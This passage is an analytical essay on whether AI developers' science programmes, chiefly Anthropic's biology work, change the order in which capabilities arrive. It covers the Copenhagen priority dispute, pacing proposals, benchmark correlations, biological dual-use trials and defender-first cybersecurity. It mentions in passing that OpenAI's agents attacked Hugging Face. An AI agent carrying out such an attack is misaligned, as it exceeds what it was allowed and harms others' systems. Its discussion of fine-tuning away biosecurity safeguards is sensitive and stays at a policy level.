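### The enzyme and the Copenhagen group

The group announced its first result on 23 September 2026. Its scientists had asked Claude agents to look for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and had supplied five examples. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain why they used language models in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. An ordinary search program sorts its findings by features chosen beforehand, so it misses oddities that nobody thought to list. A person would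 notice them but cannot read billions of sequences.

About 950 agents worked for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 of the enzymes and narrowed these to about 3,500 candidates, then to 20. One agent noticed a row of repeated DNA units, each about 200 letters long, beside the gene for an odd-looking enzyme in a jumbo phage, an unusually large bacterial virus. The arrangement resembled CRISPR, and Anthropic named enzymes of this kind array-associated reverse transcriptases, or ARTs.

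The laboratory evidence is still thin. Data from a 2022 experiment by other researchers showed that an infecting phage makes many small RNA molecules from the repeats. Anthropic's scientists then put the repeats into the bacterium *E. coli* and found small RNAs there too. They have not shown that the enzyme works or that it uses these RNAs (Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus*). Amodei nevertheless told the UN Security Council the same day that the finding, though preliminary, might be a new gene-editing mechanism. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota called the results very interesting but said they "don't demonstrate gene editing" (Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*).

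A few days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same systems for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a republished New York Times report, gives his account. He came across the enzymes in 2022, worked briefly as a consultant to a company that filed a patent covering them in 2023, and nicknamed them "jumbotrons". His group had not published its findings, but he had used Claude throughout and had shared with it a draft of his dissertation and a manuscript about the enzymes. His group had also analysed the same 2022 data a year earlier and told Claude about the result.

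Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists could not see the conversations. It had already acknowledged that earlier research had identified the enzyme, and claimed only the repeats and the neighbouring protein as new. Mestre says his group had found those more than a year earlier.

Mestre does not claim to have proof that Anthropic took his work. He told CNN that the model might have learned from it, but he thinks it more plausible that people directed the search much more than "autonomous discovery" suggests. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin noted that four of the preprint's six authors were senior molecular biologists. Yoon and colleagues cite session transcripts showing that Claude found the family by examining the DNA directly. The transcripts are good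 evidence of how the agent reached its answer, but they do not rule out that earlier training had made the pattern look interesting. The scientists' exact prompts would help show how much they steered the search, but Anthropic did not describe them in its announcement.

Mestre's claim to have been first seems solid, whatever the prompts show. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, said he had discussed these systems with Mestre for years and many in the field knew of them. Mestre is now moving his projects off Claude. His case raises the same worry about unpublished work as OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof.

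Anthropic's next result, in November, had firmer experimental support. Vaults are hollow, barrel-shaped protein structures with no known purpose, and biologists had found them mostly in animals and plants. With Claude's help, the company searched 15 billion proteins and found candidates for the main vault protein in bacteria and their viruses. When its scientists put candidate genes into *E. coli*, fifteen yielded protein they could purify, and seven of those formed vault-like particles, according to Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026). Edward Marcotte, a biochemist at the University of Texas, was not surprised by the search result, because earlier work had pointed the same way, and thought the experiments were the real advance. Leonard Rome, who discovered vaults and had joined the project as an adviser, said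 it was hard to tell how much credit belonged to Claude and how much to the company's money, which complicates Amodei's argument that ingenuity matters more than resources.

### Can AI cure most diseases in a decade?

In September 2026 Amodei wrote that AI "could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years". In his 2024 essay, the period began when powerful AI arrived, so the newer claim is bolder unless he thinks powerful AI already exists. Hassabis, who runs Isomorphic Labs, has also spoken of ending disease.

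Gustavo Sudre of King's College London objects that most of the work lies in getting from an "interesting pattern" to "useful knowledge". Yuval Elani of Imperial College London doubts that robots will soon manage the fiddly one-off tasks that a good student does almost by instinct, and thinks it will be a while before anyone can justify the hype. Anthropic largely agrees about the present. People carry out all its experiments, and Kauderer-Abrams says the company is "in the very early innings" of automating them. It is responding by investing in ways for Claude to operate laboratory equipment.

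A faster laboratory still leaves the clinical trials. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, and the statistics support him up to a point. Suppose a trial compares two equal groups, and a fraction p₁ of untreated patients and p₂ of treated patients die within a year. By the usual standards (a 5 per cent risk of a false positive and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect), each group needs about

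n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

patients. If a drug cuts deaths from 50 to 45 per cent, n is about 1,560. If it cuts them to 20 per cent, n is about 36. A trial of a very good drug can therefore be tiny.

Researchers can learn little about safety from a tiny trial. If a side effect affects one patient in 1,000, they need to treat about 3,000 people to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. A large effect also does not shorten the wait when the disease itself is slow, as Amodei recognises in the case of ageing. He thinks regulators could have approved Covid-19 vaccines in about two months instead of nine, but those vaccines had the support of Operation Warp Speed, and most drugs have no comparable programme.

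His reply also assumes that AI will find drugs with much larger effects than today's. Anthropic's results so far don't show whether it will, because the binders have not been tried as medicines and ART has no known function. He suggests that better cell models or simulations might predict what a drug will do in people, which would cut the number of failed trials. That would be the best answer to the critics, because so many drug candidates now fail. Until somebody shows that such predictions work, it is reasonable to expect faster discovery in a few fields, but not a cure for most diseases within ten years.

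### Slowing the frontier

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei explained that he had written the earlier essay to give people something inspiring to fight for, then turned to the risks. In September he went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

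That sentence covers all capabilities. Amodei does not exempt medicine or say that beneficial uses should go ahead while others wait, either in his reasons or in his three steps (outside evaluators inside each company, coordination among democracies, and then global coordination). He wants AI built at "a balanced rate" that keeps it safe while still achieving its benefits, and says that pacing does not mean halting technical progress. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, companies would use the time gained for better operations, alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside models) and testing, all of which are safety work. By the logic of the 2024 essay, delaying powerful AI by a year would also delay the cures by about a year, and Amodei evidently thinks the safety is worth the delay.

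The second part, published on 30 November, does treat one capability differently from the rest. Amodei proposes a law that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to advance the next frontier models, with an exception for safety work, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. A company could presumably use such a model for drug discovery immediately. The rule would thus favour medicine over automating AI research, much as MacAskill's scheme would, although its purpose is to prevent AI from building its successors without people.

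Anthropic adopted a shorter wait of 14 days as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this hopelessly inadequate. Under his optimistic assumption that six more generations of Claude would separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a dangerous level of capability, the waits would total 84 days. His criticism is fair if the rule stays as it is, but Amodei calls the rule a first small step. Anthropic also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, which delays all of the model's capabilities, including those in biology.

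thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts AI's great potential at the start of these essays without arguing for it. This is truer of the 2026 essays than of the 2024 one, which argues for the benefits in detail but assumes that powerful AI has arrived and everything has gone right.

### Restricting the favoured use

Anthropic promotes biology as the best use of AI but limits the biological help its models give, because the same knowledge could help someone make a weapon. Engadget's *Anthropic has set up a bio research lab for physical experiments* reports that Anthropic had recently stopped several scientists who were using its models in work on potential biological weapons. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that the company's own laboratory does not handle pathogens that can infect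 people. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* notes that Anthropic also kept the protein-binder work off its most capable model.

Kauderer-Abrams says that Anthropic is balancing faster medical research against these risks. This balance affects which capabilities come first. Safeguards that make Claude refuse some requests about viruses may delay a vaccine researcher, while a programmer improving an AI model faces no such obstacle outside the 14-day wait. Biology is the use that Anthropic praises most, but also one that it must restrict. Finkelstein guessed that Anthropic's scientists had searched for the enzyme with models that lacked the usual safeguards. If he is right, Anthropic's biologists can do things with Claude that other biologists cannot, which is defensible on safety grounds and also convenient for a company with its own drug programme.

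### The four questions

Amodei ranks biology first among the uses of AI for its benefits to people. He does not say that it should come before coding or any other capability, and in the 2024 essay the gains in biology depend on a general system that can already do nearly everything. In November 2026 he says he wants safety work to come before the automation of AI research.

He wants cures soon because people are dying of diseases that biologists may learn to cure. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But he also wants frontier AI to advance more slowly so that safety research can catch up. He rejects the idea that Anthropic is rushing to build safe AI before others build the unsafe kind.

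The claim that developing AI capabilities in a particular order lowers risk appears only in the argument about pace. Amodei expects AI systems to be among the best defences against careless or malicious AI, but he does not connect this to cures for cancer or to Anthropic's biology programme. The stated reasons for that programme are benefits to patients and credibility with customers.

Unlike most developers with a science programme, Anthropic has postponed a general model, by at least six weeks, and accepted the 14-day wait. It also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work rather than to biology, with more than 100 to follow. Amodei describes these measures as experiments.

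## What the cases share and whether a science focus changes the order

The table compares all the cases on the four questions. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each have more than one row because their reasons differed between programmes.

| Programme or statement | Puts one capability ahead of another? | Gives timing as the reason? | Says the sequence lowers a risk or raises a benefit? | Held something back or moved resources to match? |
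|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Only among scientific problems | No | Only within science | No |
| Hassabis's preferred history of AI | Yes, narrow systems before AGI | Only in hindsight | Yes | No, DeepMind sped up Gemini |
| DeepMind's mathematics | No | No | No | No |
| AI co-scientist | No | No | No | Limited access during testing, while Gemini went ahead |
| OpenAI for Science | No | No | No | Restricted one biology model, but no general model waited |
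| OpenAI's mathematics | No | No | No | No |
| OpenAI's automated researcher | Yes, an intern before a researcher | Sets dates, but not for safety | Claims that the researcher would help, not the sequence | Paused some training after a security incident, but kept the target date |
| Microsoft's humanist superintelligence | Yes, control before superintelligence | Partly | Yes, for control | Not yet tested |
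| LawZero's Scientist AI | Yes, honest prediction before agents | Yes | Yes | Works on the predictor, but cannot make others wait |
| xAI | No | No | No | No |
| Anthropic's biology programme | No | No | No | Limits biological help to prevent misuse |
| Anthropic's proposals on pace | Yes, safety work before automated AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes, a 14-day wait and a postponed model |

Developers almost never justified a science or mathematics programme by saying which capabilities should come first. Their clear claims about order concern control, honest prediction and time for safety work. Only Hassabis put scientific systems ahead of general ones, and he did so years after starting AlphaFold for other reasons. When developers held something back, they did so to test a system, prevent misuse or gain time for safety, and apparently never to let a scientific capability come first.

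A programme can change the order in which capabilities arrive without anyone planning it, just as video game chips sped up AI. A focus on science works as differential technological development only if three things are true. Developers must be able to improve AI at science without improving it equally at everything else. The abilities they improve must protect people, or at least not endanger them. And the gains must reach science broadly, including the research that would protect people.

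### Advancing scientific ability separately

AlphaFold shows that a narrow system can make progress in science separately from general capability. Epoch AI, which compiles benchmark results into an index of general capability, warns that a highly specialised model may score low on the index despite being very capable in its own field. AlphaFold could not attempt most such tests because it takes sequences as input, not questions.

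Most of the newer programmes run on general-purpose models, whose abilities tend to rise together. Epoch AI ranked models on about 15 benchmarks and calculated how well each pair of rankings agreed. It used Spearman's rank correlation, which without ties is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / (n × (n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and each d is the difference between a model's places in the two rankings. Suppose two benchmarks put five models in the same order, except that first and second place are swapped and so are third and fourth. Four of the differences are then 1, and ρ is 0.8. Epoch AI's median across all pairs was 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same type, such as two mathematics tests, and still 0.68 for benchmarks of different types, such as mathematics and coding.

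A model that ranks high in mathematics usually ranks high in programming. Some of this correlation arises only because newer models tend to be better at both, as Epoch AI acknowledges. One benchmark covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and nearly any test would rank models so far apart in age in the same order. The correlation also does not show that training a model in mathematics improves its programming, because developers may have worked on both.

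Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that a single weighted sum of benchmark scores, chosen to capture as much of the variation among models as possible, accounts for about half of it. All the benchmarks listed count positively in this sum. A second, much weaker pattern picks out models that are good at operating a computer but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that fit this pattern best are all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

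The analyst offers two possible explanations for the dominant pattern. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives all the scores, so a developer can only raise them together. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and they rise together because customers want models that do everything and developers pay for each improvement. The analyst sees the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at mathematics without further investment. The evidence is weak because the second pattern was only borderline significant.

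A developer could put science ahead of other abilities in a general-purpose model only if the contingent explanation is at least partly right. But the same explanation is a reason to doubt that any company would. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all sell their models for programming, and a company that neglected programming in favour of chemistry would lose customers to the others.

Experiments give more direct evidence about whether improving one ability improves others. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained an open model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone in two ways. One version learned to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions, and the other was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer.

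Reinforcement learning nearly doubled the model's average mathematics score, from 27.7 to 53.8 per cent. Its scores also rose on a programming benchmark, from 29.7 to 40.6 per cent, and on difficult science questions, from 42.6 to 57.7 per cent. Imitation raised the science score too, but it made the model worse at programming and much worse at following instructions. If the reinforcement learning result holds for the largest models, a developer that concentrates on mathematics will also make its models better at programming, which is a large part of AI research.

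Huan and colleagues measure the spread to other subjects by dividing the average relative gain outside mathematics by the average relative gain in mathematics. For the reinforcement learning model, this index was about 80 per cent for other reasoning tasks, mostly because the score on one planning test rose from 10.7 to 65.4 per cent. A large relative gain from a low starting point can dominate such an average, so the individual scores are a better guide than the index.

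Other groups got different results. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that training in mathematics helped with puzzles but often reduced coding performance. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), scores for code and science stayed roughly level as the models improved at mathematics, and the largest models got worse at a logic puzzle. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), researchers also tested whether training in other subjects improves mathematics. A small Qwen model gained about 20 percentage points in mathematics whichever of four subjects it was trained on. Its science improved less readily, and its logic hardly improved without logic training. If that is typical, better mathematics is partly a by-product of training a model to reason about anything.

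Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, help to explain the disagreement. They gave the same 48,000 mathematics problems to two models, one from the Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma family. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better and the other got worse. Cheng and colleagues think that reinforcement learning mostly changes which strategies a model prefers. In their simplified theory, the chance that the trained model picks a strategy that works on a new task is

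P(favoured and works) / P(favoured),

where both probabilities describe the model before training, and a strategy is favoured if the training problems rewarded it most.

Suppose a model facing a programming task tries strategy A 50 per cent of the time, B 30 per cent and C 20 per cent. Training in mathematics favours A and B, so the model stops trying C and uses the other two in the same proportion as before. Its chance of choosing a strategy that works rises from 50 to 62.5 per cent on a task where only A works, but falls from 20 per cent to zero where only C works. The same training can thus help with one task and ruin performance on another, depending on the model's earlier habits.

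Cheng and colleagues checked part of this by sorting the answers to 240 questions by strategy. In comparable samples of answers, the average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 before training to 2.66 after it. About 13 per cent of the trained model's answers used a strategy absent from the untrained model's 16 attempts at the same question, though such a strategy may be rare in the untrained model rather than new.

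The loss of variety could matter for research. Cheng and colleagues also counted the problems each model solved within 1,024 attempts. Most often, especially in mathematics, training made a single attempt more likely to succeed but reduced the share of problems solved within 1,024. On one puzzle that the untrained Qwen model rarely solved, both figures rose, from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent for one attempt and from 34 to 51 per cent for 1,024. A scientist who asks one question wants a single attempt to succeed, but OpenAI's search for a Navier–Stokes proof, with thousands of agents trying many ideas, depended more on finding a solution within many attempts.

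All these experiments used small open models and short training runs, so they are weak evidence of how far abilities spread in a model like Gemini or GPT-6. They suggest that a developer can shift a general model's abilities towards one subject, but cannot confidently predict how its abilities in other subjects will change. A developer who wanted to advance science without advancing programming would have to measure programming ability throughout training and be willing to stop if it rose.

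### Dual use in biology

Developers act as though scientific ability could be dangerous. Google commissioned evaluations of how people might misuse the AI co-scientist, OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind only to selected organisations, and Anthropic limits the help Claude gives with viruses. It is uncertain how much general models add to what a dangerous person could already do.

The best laboratory evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence: measuring tiny volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a modified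 virus and measuring genetic material. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure, which the researchers had fixed in advance, was whether a participant completed the three central tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without AI (6.6 per cent). The difference was far from statistically significant.

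AI may have helped with some of the steps. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded against 55.3 per cent of the internet group, a difference just short of significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

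The participants had trouble getting good advice from the models. In the DNA task, the models often suggested incorrect sequences and reagents. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells than people who used them less. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because it is easier to learn a manual skill by watching someone than by reading instructions.

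The trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group to finish the central tasks. So few people finished that the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success with AI. The researchers simplified some steps and supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. They caution against using the result to estimate the worst case, partly because models and their users will improve.

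AI seems to help beginners much more when the work stays on a computer. Scale Labs, with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and university researchers, found that non-experts using language models consistently outperformed people with only internet search on complex biosecurity tasks, and outperformed trained experts on several benchmarks. If both results are right, a lack of manual skill, rather than of information, now holds beginners back. Google and Anthropic are working to connect their models to laboratory equipment. That would speed up beneficial experiments but also reduce the need for the skill that the Boston participants lacked.

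If the trial shows that language models add little in the laboratory, they are fairly safe there but also not very useful, so it offers limited reassurance to supporters of AI for science. The more plausible reading is that the models help experts more than beginners. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners could not recognise wrong answers or think of the right follow-up questions, whereas trained researchers can, which may be why AI co-scientists have helped them. If so, the trial is a poor guide to what a skilled biologist with bad intentions could do. Science programmes aim to make AI more useful to skilled biologists, and although a developer can have a model refuse dangerous requests, it cannot limit the capability to people with good intentions.

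Nielsen thinks this problem is not specific to any particular model. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) argues that a system able to find important truths will inevitably come across dangerous ones nearby. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) applies the argument to biology. Someone developing a gene therapy needs to know how a virus gets past the immune system, how quickly it spreads through the body and what makes it lethal. Knowledge that lets people reduce a virus's harm will often let them increase it. Because the knowledge itself is neither good nor bad, a model cannot contain only knowledge that is good.

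Nielsen's example is Evo 2, a model trained on genetic sequences that the Arc Institute released openly. Its developers left out of the training data all viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals and plants, so the model was very poor at generating viruses that infect people. But the developers admit that further training could undo this precaution, and Nielsen points out that gene therapy companies have a commercial reason to do that. For language models, he cites a group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, which found that only a few hundred dollars of further training made an open model far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic virus.

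He also doubts that scientists can tell in advance which knowledge is dangerous. In 1954, American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb they expected to yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because one form of lithium in the bomb took part in the reaction when they had thought it wouldn't. If the specialists who built a weapon could be that wrong about it, a developer choosing "safe" areas of science will sometimes be wrong too.

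Nielsen's argument is strongest for models meant to capture how living things work in general. It is weaker for narrower tools, since a program that proves theorems or reads scans is of little use to an attacker. He concedes that his point about control is a rule of thumb, and that whether deeper knowledge does more good than harm depends on facts about the universe that logic cannot settle. The record so far is mixed, since quantum mechanics underlies both modern medicine and nuclear weapons. Even so, the argument counts against assuming that an AI programme is safer because it focuses on science. It also applies to LawZero and xAI, because a system without goals might never try to take control, and a truth-seeking one might never lie, but either could still give a dangerous answer to a person who asks for it.

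Nielsen proposes protecting the world instead of relying on restrictions inside the models. He notes that people prevent fires by spending heavily on fire-resistant materials, alarms and inspections, not by making safe matches. The biological equivalents might include buildings that stop germs from spreading and devices that detect new threats and respond to them. A science programme devoted to such protections would be differential technological development in its original sense, while one devoted to curing cancer or proving theorems would not be, however worthwhile.

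Faster science may cause harm even if it produces as many protective discoveries as dangerous ones. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, point out that technology already outpaces the people who govern it, because companies know more and pay better than governments do, and because officials have to anticipate effects that are not yet visible. Faster science would widen that gap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that scientists recognise a danger two years from now, the dangerous technique appears eight years after that, and agreeing on rules takes six years from the warning. The rules are then ready two years before the technique. If AI halves the scientific times but not the political one, the technique appears two years before the rules are ready, even though nobody chose to put danger ahead of protection.

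### Which research speeds up

A science focus could still improve matters if it sped up protective research along with everything else. A large study suggests that the gains from AI have been uneven. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, published in *Nature*, Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to recognise from titles and abstracts which papers had used AI methods, and it found about 311,000, or 0.75 per cent of the total.

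Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not and received 4.84 times as many citations. They also became leaders of research projects 1.37 years earlier. To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues placed papers in a mathematical space where those on similar subjects lie close together, then measured how widely samples of papers were spread. Samples of AI papers were spread 4.63 per cent less widely than samples of other papers, and the range was narrower in more than 70 per cent of over 200 sub-fields. Papers that built on the same AI work also engaged with one another 22 per cent less.

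Hao and colleagues' explanation is that AI draws scientists towards areas with plenty of data, where it tends to automate established fields instead of opening new ones. Individual scientists have good reason to go along because they gain papers and citations, even if science as a whole explores less.

The estimated benefits to individual scientists are less solid than the estimated narrowing of science's focus. The 2024 preprint *AI Expands Scientists' Impact but Contracts Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues), which drew on more papers than the published version, reported that AI users published 67 per cent more papers and became leaders about four years sooner. The published version put their output at about three times that of other scientists and the career advantage at less than half the earlier estimate. The estimated narrowing changed only slightly, from 4.96 to 4.63 per cent.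 Ambitious scientists may also be quicker to adopt AI, which could explain some of the advantage. Hao and colleagues compared people with similar early careers and still found an advantage, but such a comparison cannot capture everything that makes a scientist productive.

The narrowing of nearly 5 per cent also needs caution, because it compares AI papers with other papers. AI papers were too small a share of the total to have narrowed science as a whole by that much. Most of the methods in the study also predate today's language models. Hao and colleagues found a consistent pattern for generative AI, but call that analysis preliminary. A scientist who uses ChatGPT to read outside their own field may well cover a broader range of topics than one who used an image classifier in 2016.

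AlphaFold had, at least in part, the opposite effect, because it gave researchers information that they used to study neglected proteins. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that after DeepMind released hundreds of thousands of predicted structures in July 2021, basic research on proteins with no previously known structure rose by 15 to 40 per cent relative to proteins that already had one.

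Hill and Stein also found that the overall rate at which scientists determine structures by experiment has barely changed. The analysis that DeepMind cited for AlphaFold's anniversary had found a large increase among the system's users, but this result makes a large general increase less likely. Basic research has broadened, but Hill and Stein found no sign so far that early drug development has turned to the newly accessible proteins.

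These studies suggest that AI speeds up research where data exist, and that new data can redirect it. AI is therefore less useful against threats that nobody has met yet, because a disease that has never appeared leaves no records for a model to learn from. But governments and charities could influence the order of discoveries by paying for new data, for example on airborne infection or broad antiviral drugs. IFP recommended opening up neglected scientific data for this reason, and AlphaFold's database shows how much a large new source of information can do. General access to a chatbot would not have the same effect, since scientists would mostly use it for the work they already do.

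### Defenders first in cybersecurity

Developers do argue about order in cybersecurity. In Dublin, Hassabis suggested that defenders repair software before a model's general release. He gave the timing as the reason and explained how this order lowers a risk. According to Cybernews, he wanted to "asymmetrically power the defenders". He also wanted companies and governments to build secure places for testing autonomous agents, and to bring in containment experts from biology and nuclear safety.

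The argument is easiest to see in cybersecurity, where a head start can let defenders fix the specific flaws an attacker would use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model can find 500 serious flaws in widely used software, and that the software's owners need 60 days to repair them. If everyone gets the model on the same day, attackers have up to 60 days to exploit the flaws. If the owners get it 60 days earlier, they can repair all 500 before attackers have the model. The real advantage would be smaller, because some owners never install repairs and attackers may get a rival's model sooner.

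A head start helps much less in parts of biology, as IFP recognised. Knowing about a weakness in the human immune system does not let anyone repair it in 60 days, because a vaccine needs experiments, trials, factories and people willing to take it. Similarly, Hassabis said in Dublin that AI can propose a hypothesis in physics, chemistry or biology, but scientists still have to test it in the real world. Early access to a biological model therefore brings someone only slightly closer to a defence, whereas a software company with early access may be able to repair a flaw the same day.

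Cybersecurity also has obvious defenders. A program's owner can repair it without asking anyone and loses money if a criminal breaks in. Nielsen argues that markets supply safety well when the harm from failure is immediate and easy to trace, as in aviation, and badly when it falls on everyone or takes years to appear. A break-in has a known victim and date, and often a measurable financial loss. The harm from a widely useful piece of biological knowledge may come years later, through people who never dealt with the company that helped discover it. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents also gave developers a recent example of AI hacking to worry about, while no comparable accident has forced them to discuss the order in which biological capabilities should be developed.

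A further reason is that the cybersecurity argument requires little sacrifice from a developer. It may have to delay general release by some weeks, and the defenders who get the model early may become paying customers. It does not have to stop building anything, because the argument concerns who gets a capability first, not which capability is built first. An equivalent argument for science would require delaying something else until the cures arrive, probably general models and automated AI research, which are the most valuable things these companies are building. Developers can praise science without delaying either, so they have little reason to make an argument that would commit them to doing so.

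A cybersecurity-style promise would work in one part of biology. A developer could withhold a powerful biological design model until most DNA synthesis firms had adopted the screening that IFP favours. That screening would protect people against several later models, much as a repaired program stays repaired. But the science programme would have to wait until the protection was in place.
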